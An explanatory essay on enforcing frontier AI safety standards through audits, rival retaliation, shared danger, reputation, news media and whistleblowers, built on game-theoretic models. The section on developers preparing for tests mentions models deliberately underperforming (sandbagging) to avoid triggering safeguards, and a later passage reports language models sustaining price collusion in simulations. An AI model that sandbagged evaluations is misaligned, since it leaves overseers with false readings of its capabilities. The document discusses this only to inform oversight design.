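In December 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as an ordinary customer. A few government institutes had also seen internal documents or a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Developers very rarely let outsiders examine a model's internals.

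Each assessment covered a single point in time under a confidential contract, and hardly any covered how the company made its decisions. Specialised evaluators and government institutes together employed perhaps a few hundred people to work on frontier AI. Some leading developers have since promised to let evaluators work inside the company, and if they do, auditors could see much more.

### Should developers choose their own auditors?

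Companies in many industries choose and pay their own auditors, and some people defend this arrangement. Brundage and colleagues argue that governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, and that private auditors can adapt faster to new technology. The example of Underwriters Laboratories, which tests consumer products, shows that companies will pay for a strict test if customers avoid products without its mark.

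The argument against letting companies hire their own auditors is that an auditor wants to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals, as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. California bans fees that depend on the audit's result, which removes the most direct incentive to report good results, but an auditor may still expect to lose the next contract if its report is harsh. In Gujarat, auditors reported that dirty plants were clean even without such fees.

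Standard limits on how much an auditor can depend on one client would be hard to apply to frontier AI. In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor that worked only for the six companies in the White House Accord, and earned the same amount from each, would get 17% of its fees from each. Qualified people are also scarce, and many of those who know enough to audit a frontier developer own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they examine, but would let other team members take part if they disclose theirs.

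They don't recommend a particular way to pay auditors, but they want progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. These include payment by insurers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the industry. Payment by insurers is attractive because insurers lose money if an auditor understates a risk. A levy would most resemble Gujarat's central fund.

Central payment alone would still leave evaluators under pressure to please developers, because even non-profits that take no money from a developer need its permission to see its next model. A developer that dislikes a report can decline to invite the evaluators back. Gujarat's reform covered plants that were legally required to have an audit, so the nearest equivalent for AI would combine random assignment of auditors with a legal right of access. Random assignment would also stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor, though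 with so few qualified organisations there might be only two or three to choose from.

### When developers prepare for the test

A developer that knows what an auditor will measure can improve the measured result without improving anything else. In 2015, for example, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test. The cars ran cleanly during the test but emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers had discovered the difference by measuring emissions during ordinary driving.

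AI developers have similar opportunities. If the questions in a safety test become known, a developer can train its model on them, either deliberately or because they turn up in its training data. The model may then pass without being any safer. A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, when a high score would trigger extra safeguards. In that case, even the developer may not know the result is wrong.

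Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors keep their questions private and plant distinctive phrases in them, so that they can later check whether a model has trained on the test. They also suggest that auditors verify that the model they examined is the one customers use. But outsiders can't judge the quality of a test they can't see, so someone else, such as an oversight body, has to check the auditor's methods.

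Companies can also weaken the evidence that auditors rely on. In another of Burnat and Davidson's simulations, a company with an unfavourable figure bases its report on 100 cases instead of 1,000. The auditor has to allow for chance error, which is larger in a smaller sample. If the company reports 40%, an honest error of about 3 percentage points is plausible with 1,000 cases, and one of almost 10 points is plausible with 100, so an exaggeration of 5 points would stand out only in the larger sample. An auditor can prevent this by rejecting any report based on fewer than, say, 500 cases.

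There is little direct evidence that AI companies game their audits. Burnat and Davidson cite inconsistencies in what online platforms report under the EU's Digital Services Act, but the study that documented them did not establish that the platforms intended to mislead anyone. Frontier developers have also had few audits to game. Gaming could become more common once a failed audit costs a developer money, because a developer gains more from learning what the audit tests for when the penalty is larger.

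An auditor that reuses its tests should therefore expect its detection rate to fall. With the numbers from the inspection game, if the rate falls from 0.5 to 0.2, every audit costs the auditor more than it is worth, and the share of developers that break the standard rises from half to all.

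## Restraint among rivals without a regulator

An audit deters a breach only if someone acts on the findings. Where no authority can act, rival developers may. If one developer breaks a shared standard, the others can stop keeping it too, and the first developer then loses whatever it gained from their restraint. A serious accident would also cost a developer money, whether or not any official responded. Either prospect can deter a breach, as a fine would. Customers may also punish a breach, but neither mechanism depends on them.

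### Retaliation

Suppose two developers choose every year whether to keep a standard. Each earns 3 a year if both keep it and 1 if both break it. A developer that breaks it while its rival complies earns 5. Both keep the standard until a breach is discovered, then never keep it again, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger. The sanction probability q is now the chance that a breach in a given year is discovered and sets off this retaliation.

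1. A developer that breaks the standard for one year gains 5 − 3 = 2.
2. With probability q, cooperation then ends, and the developer earns 1 instead of 3 in every later year. Losing 2 a year from next year onwards is worth 2 × δ/(1 − δ) today.
3. Complying is at least as profitable if q × 2 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2.

In general, the condition is

q ≥ ((1 − δ)/δ) × (gain from cheating)/(loss from breakdown)

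with both amounts per year. This is the compliance condition again, except that F is now the value of future cooperation. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, derive an equivalent formula for two sellers who keep their prices high.

With these profits, q must be at least 0.11 to deter cheating when δ is 0.9, and at least 0.67 when δ is 0.6. Below a δ of 0.5, even certain discovery doesn't deter it. Slow discovery also weakens deterrence. If a rival is sure to find out eventually, and the cheating continues until then, retaliation can still deter a breach that takes six years to discover, provided δ is 0.9. When δ is 0.6, discovery must come within a year.

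#### What lowers the discount factor

The discount factor in this condition reflects both impatience and the chance that the rivalry will still exist in its present form next year, since a threat about next year cannot deter anyone if the rivalry will have ended by then. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) makes this point about companies that run AI models for others and put down a deposit as a guarantee of honesty. It estimates that between 0.5% and 1.5% of these companies leave the scheme each day, while ordinary discounting at 5% to 10% a year reduces the value of future payoffs by less than 0.03% a day.

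A race with a near end has the same effect on AI developers. Suppose a developer discounts money by 5% a year and sees a one-in-twenty chance each year that someone wins the race for good. Its δ is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.9, and q must be at least 0.11. If it puts the chance of such a win at one in three each year, δ falls to 0.63 and q must be at least 0.58. If everyone knows exactly when the race will end, retaliation fails altogether. Nobody has a reason to comply in the last year, so nobody can lose anything by cheating in the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

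A decisive prize also raises the gain from cheating. With δ at 0.9, increasing that gain from 2 to 10 raises the required chance of discovery, q, from 0.11 to 0.56. Above a gain of 18, even certain discovery wouldn't deter cheating. This is why copying a rival's last move didn't help in the short race that Han and colleagues modelled. By the time the safe firm retaliated, the unsafe one had a winning lead.

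#### False alarms and forgiveness

Keppo and colleagues assume that nobody ever mistakes compliance for a breach. Developers could easily make that mistake, because an unusually fast release may suggest skipped tests. Let q₀ be the chance of a false alarm in a year when everyone complies. With the profits above, the condition becomes q ≥ (1 − δ)/δ + 2q₀. A false-alarm rate of 5% raises the required q from 0.11 to 0.21 when δ is 0.9. Cooperation then lasts 20 years on average, even if nobody cheats.

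Temporary retaliation limits this damage. With δ at 0.9 and a 50% chance of discovery, three years without cooperation deter a breach as well as a permanent breakdown would. But developers may resume cooperation sooner, because both lose money while the standard is suspended. A developer that expects this has less reason to comply.

#### Many possible outcomes

Meeting the condition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each developer expects the other to break the standard every year, neither gains by keeping it. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), a study of people playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma with an AI system, notes that mutual defection is an equilibrium of every such game.

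There are many equilibria between full compliance and none. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what it could secure alone, even if they observe each other imperfectly. Two developers could therefore settle on a strict standard, a weak one, or one that favours the larger company. A public pledge may help by establishing which of these to expect.

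### Shared danger

Retaliation restrains a developer only if a rival notices and responds. A shared danger can restrain a developer more directly, because the developer may suffer from an accident it causes. In the earlier example of two developers, a large enough shared loss turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models this kind of shared danger over time.

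Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a stop to top speed. Safety, meaning the state of safety research and society's preparations, advances at a fixed fraction g of top speed. No disaster can happen while the leading firm is level with safety or behind it. Once that firm moves ahead of safety, a disaster may happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's progress, where α is larger than β.

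The firms can race, which means developing at top speed forever. Or they can pace, which means moving forward together at the speed of safety. If one firm falls behind while they are pacing, it may hurry to catch up while the leader waits. Suppose the danger beyond the safety threshold is a constant rate λ per year. The possible equilibria then depend on two cutoffs:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can only race.
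- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

A racing firm moves faster than a pacing firm by 1 − g. If both race, their profits grow faster than if both pace, but only by (1 − g)(α − β), because each firm's progress partly cancels the other's. If the danger is smaller than that, both prefer racing to pacing. A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress continues either way. If the danger exceeds (1 − g)α, a firm with a small lead gains by slowing for a while against a rival that always races, so perpetual racing can't be an equilibrium.

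#### A numerical case

If α is 0.5, β is 0.4, g is 0.5 and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 0.2 a year, a year at top speed raises a firm's own profit by about 65%, while a year of its rival's progress lowers it by about a third. Profits rise by about 11% a year if both firms race and by about 5% if both pace. The cutoffs are 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The table, derived from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, gives the value of each firm's future profits as a multiple of its current annual profit when both firms start level with safety. The last column covers progress that a firm hides from its rival.

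| Danger (λ per year) | Both race | Both pace | Possible equilibria | Longest hidden lead time at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 7.7 | 6.7 | Racing only | None |
| 0.06 | 6.3 | 6.7 | Both | 4 months |
| 0.10 | 5.0 | 6.7 | Both | 20 months |
| 0.15 | 4.0 | 6.7 | Both | 44 months |
| 0.30 | 2.5 | 6.7 | Pacing only | Any |

At a danger of 0.10, which is close to a 10% chance of disaster each year, each firm gets a third more value if both pace than if both race. They may still race, because neither can get the other to slow down just by slowing down itself.

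In the middle range, the threat of retaliation can keep both firms pacing. Both pace until one departs from the plan, then both race forever. If each firm sees the other's progress immediately, a firm that cheats gains nothing before its rival responds. Below the lower cutoff, the threat does not work because both firms earn more by racing than by pacing.

#### What moves the cutoffs

Faster progress in safety favours pacing, because the firms give up less speed by waiting for it. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the numerical case, the cutoffs fall from 0.05 and 0.25 to 0.02 and 0.10. Funding safety research can therefore make restraint easier to sustain as well as make the technology safer. Greater danger also favours pacing. Patience does too, provided the danger grows as the firms move further past safety, because a patient firm gives more weight to the later, more dangerous years of the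 race.

Stronger rivalry leads firms to prefer joint restraint at a lower level of danger. Raising β from 0.4 to 0.45 halves the lower cutoff to 0.025, because joint racing earns firms little when they mostly take customers from each other. But the upper cutoff doesn't change, and racing remains an equilibrium over just as wide a range.

Whether restraint is worthwhile also depends on where the firms start. If both are already past the safety threshold, they have to stop and wait for safety to catch up, and the danger continues while they wait. In the numerical case, waiting is better than racing only if the wait is shorter than about 28 months at a danger of 0.10, or about 7 months at 0.06. Several AI executives called in September 2026 for pacing frontier AI development. In this model, firms would find that worthwhile only if safety research weren't already too far behind.

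### Hidden progress

Companies use their newest models internally before they release them, so a rival sees only how advanced a developer's models were some months ago. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. A firm that secretly races for the whole lag builds up a lead before its rival can respond and keeps much of the benefit afterwards.

The last column of the table shows the longest lag, the measure of secrecy, at which pacing still holds. At a danger of 0.06, pacing fails if the lag exceeds four months, while at 0.10 the limit is 20 months. Above the upper cutoff, secrecy no longer matters because a firm has its own reason to hold back, and below the lower cutoff, openness can't help. Fudenberg and Koh point out that outside evaluators who work within a company and report on its unreleased models would shorten the lag. Between the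 cutoffs, an audit can therefore support restraint even if no one imposes a fine.

A firm may also learn late that its rival has stopped. In a companion model in *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) suppose that a firm can stop for good, but its rival learns of this only after a random delay. Until then the rival keeps advancing, so the firm that stopped first loses ground and the danger continues. If the average delay is too long, racing forever is self-enforcing, even though both firms would be better off if both stopped.

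Faster news doesn't always help, because a firm also loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. In one example, each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival is the kind that would ever stop. If the model's unit of time is a year, both firms may stop at once when news takes more than about 28 months to arrive on average. Between 28 and 7 months, every equilibrium is a race to disaster, and below 7 months stopping becomes possible again. The example assumes an extreme danger, about a 63% chance of disaster in a year, so the direction of the effect is more useful than the figures.

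### How much detection is enough

Two studies of agreements between states put numbers on the detection such restraint would need.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreed pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower six months behind. A country's payoff is 3.2 if it secretly advances and succeeds, 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. If a country's secret work is caught in time, its rival resumes development and both race.

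If p is the chance of being caught in time, cheating yields 3.2 − 2.2p on average, while keeping the agreement yields 2.5. Cheating therefore has no advantage once p reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. A cheat would still succeed about 68% of the time at that level, but neither country would gain on average by trying, because a successful breach raises its payoff by only 0.7 and getting caught lowers it by 1.5.

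This may not satisfy a government that cares about security, because it can't be sure of its rival's payoffs. If it has misjudged them, it faces a two-in-three chance of losing the race. Cutting a cheat's chance of success to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, which in Gan's example is more than three times what either country would be willing to pay for.

The pause also needs more monitoring as it goes on. Both countries keep adding chips while their models stand still, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. The follower needs 12 months to catch up if it starts at the beginning of the pause, but less than 6 months if it starts two years in. With the costs Gan assumes, the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it prevents an agreement from the start.

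Gan also finds a case where shared danger weakens the threat of retaliation. If a race would probably end in catastrophe, a country that catches its rival cheating may prefer to keep waiting than to race. The rival can foresee this, so no amount of monitoring deters a breach. In a version of the model where racing has an 80% chance of causing catastrophe, the threat to resume racing becomes believable only after about six months of safety research has made a race less dangerous. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, very high danger deters cheating directly, because a disaster would end the cheater's own profits.

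#### Verification through chips

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider another way to detect breaches: a secure processor attached to each AI chip that can prove what the chip has done. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1 and the value of winning a race at U. A race ends in catastrophe with probability D, and the first side to cheat wins it with probability W if there is no catastrophe. Losing is worth nothing. The agreement is stable if

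U × (1 − D) × W < 1

If the value of winning, U, is 1.5 and D is 10%, cheating is worthwhile only if the first to cheat has more than a 74% chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie think chip-based verification could expose a breach early enough to keep that chance well below 74%, perhaps near 50%. If U is 2, the threshold falls to 56%.

If D is above 1 − 1/U, the agreement is stable however good the cheat's chances are. For a prize of 1.5, the threshold is a one-in-three chance of catastrophe. (The report prints this threshold as 1/U, but its inequality gives 1 − 1/U.) Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that it is unrealistic to treat losing to a rival as equal to a catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of nothing, the 74% limit would fall to about 68%.

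#### What carries over to companies

The same arithmetic applies to companies, because it requires only each party's payoffs and the chance of detection. A modest chance of detection can deter a company that expects to lose much more from a breakdown than it would gain from a successful breach. But companies differ from the states in these models in several ways.

Leading developers are often closer to each other than Gan's two countries are, which leaves less time to respond. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If two rivals are level and any lead is decisive, no amount of monitoring is enough.

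Companies also have no spy agencies and can't demand to inspect a rival's data centres, although employees who change jobs may bring information with them. A company can't lose more than it owns, so it gives less weight to a catastrophe than a government should. Companies do have the advantage that courts can enforce contracts between them, whereas a state that breaks a treaty usually answers to no court. Competition law limits how far developers can use that advantage.

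### Rivals that doubt the danger

Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the danger. Suppose instead that, in the numerical case, one developer puts it at 0.10 a year and its rival puts it at 0.03. The rival values racing at 7.7 times its current profit and pacing at 6.7 times, so it races. The more cautious developer then does best by racing too, because it would hold back against a constant racer only if it put the danger above 0.25.

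Such a disagreement is easy to imagine. Aarne and Petrie cite a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Spread evenly over ten years, a 5% chance is a danger of about 0.005 a year, a tenth of the lower cutoff in the numerical case, so a developer with that view would race. The estimate would be higher if it included smaller accidents that could also end a company's profits, for example by leading governments to close the industry down. But a developer has an interest in believing that its own product is safe, and nothing in these models corrects that belief before a disaster.

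### More rivals and newcomers

The models of shared danger have two firms, while six companies signed the White House Accord. Deterring cheating through retaliation gets harder as the number of developers grows. In an extreme case, a developer that cheats takes the whole market for a year, and a breakdown leaves everyone with nothing. For N equal developers, the gain from cheating is N − 1 times the yearly loss from breakdown. With δ at 0.9, the required probability of discovery, q, rises from 0.11 for two developers to 0.56 for six, and at ten developers discovery must be certain.

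Keppo and colleagues observed something similar when they had language models set prices in a simulated market. Two patient sellers kept prices about 22% above the competitive level, and three kept them 36% above it. With four sellers the figure fell to 11%, and five failed to coordinate within 1,000 rounds. Pairing a patient seller with one that gave no weight to future rounds cut the two-seller figure from 22% to 10%. They ran each version only ten times, and setting prices is simpler than judging whether a rival has tested a model properly, but the pattern matches what economists expect of human sellers.

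Having more firms is less of a problem for restraint when the danger is high enough and each firm can see immediately that another has stopped. Under these conditions, the last firm still developing in *Racing to Ruin* prefers to stop. The other firms can foresee this, so the argument holds for any number of firms.

A newcomer doesn't yet earn the profits that cooperation protects, so it has little to lose from a breakdown. It may do no harm at first, because the danger in Fudenberg and Koh's models depends only on the most advanced firm. The newcomer becomes a problem when it reaches the frontier and has to decide whether to stop there.

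Gan's model suggests that this could take longer than the newcomer's distance behind the leader implies. A follower six months behind needs 12 months to reach a leader that has stopped, because about four-fifths of its initial progress comes from copying the leader, and less remains to copy as the gap closes. If all its progress came from its own research, it would need only about six months. The billions of dollars needed to build a frontier model also limit how many newcomers can try.

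### Competition law

Developers that agree to delay their next models are also agreeing to compete less. Competition law generally forbids rivals from fixing prices or restricting output together, and an agreement to slow development could look like either a safety measure or a cartel. A developer that slows down on its own, hoping others will follow, runs much less legal risk but has less assurance that they will.

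Authorities have reason to be suspicious, because the same mechanism sustains safety standards and high prices. Rivals forgo a quick profit because each can detect a breach and retaliate. Better information helps sustain both. Keppo and colleagues found in their experiment that prices fell from 22% to 7% above the competitive level when only one of the two sellers could see its rival's past prices. They connect this finding with the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, in which the department objected to competitors sharing information. Developers that exchange launch dates and test results to check on one another could face a similar objection, though test results are easier to justify on safety grounds.

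In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) argues that developers will keep giving up safety until they can coordinate without breaking antitrust law. He proposes that Congress make them join an industry body with power to write and enforce safety rules, under a federal agency that could overrule it. His model is FINRA, which oversees more than 3,000 US brokerage firms. Because its powers rest on a statute, those firms can follow common standards of conduct without antitrust liability. The Frontier Model Forum, an association that includes every major US developer except xAI, has no such protection.

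Thomas was a law student writing an opinion piece, and he names no case in which antitrust law stopped a safety agreement, so it is unclear how large an obstacle the law is. His solution would also require a regulator. Independent evaluators might be a lighter remedy. If each developer invited them in separately and they published their findings, rivals could learn about one another without exchanging information directly. Using an intermediary doesn't remove the legal risk, since RealPage was one too, but published findings look less like a private arrangement among competitors because customers and regulators can also read them.

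## Reputation as the penalty

A developer that breaks a safety promise may lose customers, staff, investors and public trust. No law sets the size of this loss, but it counts towards F like a fine and could easily be the largest part. The developer in the earlier example has revenue of $52 billion a year, keeps half of any extra revenue after costs and gains $25 million by releasing a model a week early. If a scandal drove away 1% of its business for a year, it would lose $260 million in profit, so a 10% chance of that scandal would be enough to deter the breach. If the scandal drove away only 0.1%, exposure would have to be almost certain to deter it.

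For reputation to work as a penalty, someone must observe the breach, people must attribute it to the developer, and enough of them must care about it to act. The probabilities of these steps multiply, as the parts of q do. If each is 40%, only about 6% of breaches lead to any penalty for the developer.

People often blame someone other than the AI's developer. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) describes lawyers who filed court papers citing cases that chatbots had invented. Courts punished the lawyers, including one in Texas who had to pay $2,000. Even customers who know who is at fault may stay if they like the product or would find it hard to switch.

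### Users who judge the regulator

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users, developers and regulators who each copy their most successful peers. In each encounter, one user decides whether to adopt a product, one developer decides whether to make it safe, and one regulator decides whether to enforce the rules. The developer earns 4 if the user adopts, and making the product safe costs it 0.5. An enforcing regulator fines an unsafe developer 1.5. The regulator also receives 4 in funding if the user adopts, and proper enforcement costs it 0.5 in the low-cost case and 5 in the high-cost case.

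Safety pays for the developer if

(share of users who adopt) × (share of regulators who enforce) × 1.5 ≥ 0.5

This is the same compliance condition, and it holds if, for example, all users adopt and a third of regulators enforce. But a regulator gets the same funding whether it enforces or not, so it saves money by not enforcing. Enforcement therefore dies out however large the fine is, and so does safe development. Users then adopt unsafe products if these are still slightly useful, and otherwise refuse AI altogether.

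Rewarding regulators for each unsafe developer they catch produces the same cycle as the inspection game. With a net reward of 1.5 and an enforcement cost of 0.5, enforcement is worthwhile for a regulator only while more than a third of developers are unsafe.

The result changes when users can see each regulator's record and adopt only under a good one. Skipping enforcement would then save a regulator 0.5 but lose it 4 in funding, so it enforces, and developers comply because the fine exceeds the cost of safety. This incentive fails when enforcement costs 5, which is more than the funding that adoption brings. In that case, discerning users can make things worse, because they turn down unsafe products that would still have helped them a little.

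In this model, users punish the regulator, but a fine is still needed to deter the developer. Under a voluntary standard, customers could punish private auditors in the same way. If customers accepted certificates only from auditors with a good record, careless auditors would lose business. Customers would need to know which auditor tested which model, which is one reason Alalawi and colleagues recommend a public register of models.

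### News media as a soft regulator

Most users cannot investigate a developer themselves, but a journalist might be able to. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) ask whether news coverage can replace a regulator. Their model has no regulator, and users can adopt every product, refuse every product, follow a free news source that guesses at random, or pay for one that investigates. Developers again choose between safe and unsafe products.

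In one version, the good source is right 90% of the time. A sale is worth 0.4 to the developer, and safety costs it 0.2. Among users who follow the good source, an unsafe developer loses 90% of its sales and a safe one loses 10%, because the source sometimes condemns a safe product. The developer therefore compares the cost of safety with the difference between these losses:

(q − q₀) × F ≥ G

Here q is the chance that an unsafe developer loses the sale, and q₀ is the chance that a safe one does. If every user follows the good source, the left side is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and developers do better by being safe. That changes if fewer than about 63% of users follow the source, or if all users follow it but its accuracy is below 75%. At 50% accuracy, safe and unsafe developers are equally likely to lose the sale, so reputation gives them no reason to comply.

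Users will give up some payoff for good reporting only when the information is useful to them. The table gives a user's average payoff when a safe product adds 0.4, an unsafe one subtracts 0.8 and following the good source subtracts 0.05.

| Share of developers that are safe | Refuse everything | Follow the good source | Adopt everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | −0.04 | −0.56 |
| 60% | 0 | 0.13 | −0.08 |
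| 95% | 0 | 0.29 | 0.34 |

Users do best by relying on good reporting when between about 30% and 88% of developers are safe. Above that range, users stop paying for reporting and adopt every system, which lets unsafe developers return. Below it, they refuse every system, so no developer has a reason to pay for safety.

The simulations show both outcomes. When half of the developers started out safe, good reporting and safe development rose and fell in cycles, but when only 45% did, the market collapsed, with no users and no safe products. With slightly different costs, 38.6% of more than a million starting points ended in collapse. Simulated users and developers could escape the collapse if they occasionally tried something at random. Safe development also broke down once safety cost more than about 0.25 or good reporting more than about 0.35.

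Correia da Fonseca and colleagues treat the news sources as fixed, but investigations cost money and a publisher may prefer to guess. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, let publishers choose. Investigating pays if its cost is less than

(share of users who follow the media) × (chance that a guess is wrong) × (reward for being right + loss from being wrong)

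If guesses are wrong half the time and the reward and loss are each worth 1, a publisher will spend up to 1 on an investigation when every user follows the media, but only up to 0.5 when half of them do. If publishers investigate developers, nobody buys an unsafe product, so developers are better off making safe ones, even without a regulator, as long as safety costs less than a sale is worth. Real newspapers face an obstacle that the model leaves out, because competitors can repeat a story within minutes without paying for the investigation.

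### Users who trust or check

Business customers often use the same AI system for years, so they can learn from experience. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) model a user who deals with one developer for ten rounds, and they define trust as checking less often. Some users always adopt, some never do, and others check each round and stop using a product they find unsafe. Another group checks until it has seen three safe rounds, then checks only a quarter of the time. A final group checks less often after three unsafe rounds.

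The developer earns 4 from each round in which the user adopts, and safety costs it 0.5 a round. If the user checks, an unsafe developer sells in only one of ten rounds and averages 0.4 a round, compared with 3.5 for a safe developer. Even without a fine, safety would be more profitable against this user at any cost below 3.6. If the user always adopts, the unsafe developer averages 4 a round, and only a fine larger than 0.5 can deter it.

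Most markets contain both users who check and users who don't. If there is no fine and those who don't check always adopt, the payoffs imply that the developer does better by being safe once about 14% of users check (0.5/3.6). A minority who check can therefore protect everyone else, provided the developer can't tell the two groups apart and sell each a different product.

But the minority of users who check bear the cost of checks that mostly find nothing. Once developers are reliably safe, users who never check do better, and others copy them. If everyone adopts without checking, the market stays safe only if the fine exceeds the cost of safety. In simulations with a fine of just 0.1, developers stayed safe when checks cost little. When a check cost 0.5, safe and unsafe periods alternated. When it cost 1, which was a quarter of a safe product's value to the user, the market ended with unsafe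 products and no users. Simulated users who learned by trial and error coped with higher checking costs, because some of them always kept checking.

Bashir and colleagues write that unsafe development remains attractive in longer relationships unless penalties grow too. Their formula implies the opposite when users check. Without a fine, developing safely is the better choice for the developer if safety costs up to 2 in a two-round relationship and up to 3.6 in a ten-round one, because a longer relationship gives the developer more future sales to lose.

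A developer in this model is either safe in every round or unsafe in every round. A real developer could be safe until its customers relaxed and then become unsafe, and a customer who checked a quarter of the time would need four rounds on average to notice. Customers also can't check everything a safety standard covers. A law firm can find invented cases in a chatbot's answers, but it can't tell whether the developer tested if the model would help with biological weapons.

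Customers can also learn from one another. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) models a community choosing between an AI agent that seeks approval and one that tries to limit harm. Shared experience leads people to abandon the approval-seeking agent only after enough of them have adopted the other. Below that level, people drift back to the approval-seeking agent.

#### When language models play these games

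Two groups gave the roles in these games to language models, and some results departed from the theory. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, used GPT-4o and Mistral Large. Without information about regulators' records, the GPT-4o users mostly refused to adopt, even in some cases where the theory predicts widespread adoption. The Mistral users trusted little even when they could base their trust on the regulator's record. In the experiments by Balabanova and colleagues, regulators mostly failed to enforce even when the media were watching them, which the theory did not predict. The models' choices may have reflected opinions about AI in their training data, so the experiments are weak evidence about real customers.

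### Does the penalty exist in practice?

Companies do tell investors that AI could damage their reputations. Microsoft's annual report of August 2018, quoted in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), warned that flawed AI could cause "brand or reputational harm". But such warnings also protect a company against shareholder lawsuits, and Microsoft's gave no estimate of the loss.

Bad publicity has changed what technology companies do. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues give the example of Google, which adjusted its AI search answers in 2024 after one of them recommended putting glue on pizza. Apple apologised in 2019 after The Guardian reported that contractors were listening to private Siri recordings, and it began asking users for permission. Both problems were embarrassing and cheap to fix. Neither case involved a published safety standard, and neither shows how many customers left.

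Stronger evidence comes from event studies, which measure how far a company's share price falls when misconduct becomes public. Subtracting the fine and other direct costs leaves an estimate of the reputational loss. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) studied British financial penalties and found reputational losses nearly nine times as large as the fines. These losses followed misconduct that harmed customers or investors, but not misconduct that harmed third parties. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) similarly found in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* that polluting companies lost market value, but only about as much as their legal penalties, with little sign of a separate reputational loss.

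Many AI safety standards exist to protect third parties, such as the victims of a cyberattack or a biological weapon. If investors treat AI developers as they treat polluters, the reputational penalty will be weakest for the breaches that worry the public most. A developer that lies to its customers about safety is more like the companies that did lose their reputation, because customers may wonder what else it has lied about.

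Studies of AI and share prices have not settled whether a company's share price falls when it breaks a safety promise. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) used 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles and found that exposure to at least one kind of AI-risk news affects stock returns. Those risks are shared across the market, whereas a reputational penalty has to fall on the company that broke its promise. The articles date from 2016 to 2025, when neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly traded, so neither had a daily share price.

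Two cases show how much business a company can lose after an accident. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) calculates that Boeing's 737 made up 48% of combined deliveries of the 737 and its main rival, the Airbus A320 family, in 2018. After two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX, that share fell to 9% in 2020, and it had recovered only to 31% by 2024. After a car run by the robotaxi company Cruise dragged a pedestrian in 2023, California suspended the company's permits for driverless cars. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business the next year.

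Regulators caused much of the damage in both cases. They grounded the 737 MAX, so Boeing couldn't deliver it even to airlines that still wanted it, and they suspended the permits Cruise needed to operate driverless cars in California. People were also killed or badly hurt in both cases, whereas most breaches of an AI safety standard, such as a skipped test, injure nobody at the time.

A good reputation can make the penalty larger. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* cites a 2006 study by Rhee and Haunschild in which highly regarded firms suffered more in the market from each incident. A developer that markets itself as careful therefore has more to lose from a broken promise, which makes its promises more credible. A start-up not known for safety has little reputation to lose.

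### Whistleblowers

Employees know about breaches that no customer or journalist could see. Suppose 50 people know that a developer skipped a test and each has a 2% chance of telling an outsider. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one tells an outsider is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If only ten people know, it is 18%. A developer that wants to hide a breach therefore has a reason to tell fewer people, which is harder when many teams work on a release.

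The independence assumption probably makes these figures too high. Colleagues face the same pressures, and each may wait for someone else to speak. Many also own shares in the company. An employee with $5 million in shares would lose $500,000 if a scandal cut their value by a tenth, and might lose the job as well.

Contracts can also stop people from speaking out. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues recount that the news site Vox revealed in 2024 that OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing employees from criticising the company, and that OpenAI then removed the clauses. This reporting made later whistleblowing easier. California's SB 53 protects employees who report to the authorities, but it may not protect those who go to a newspaper instead.

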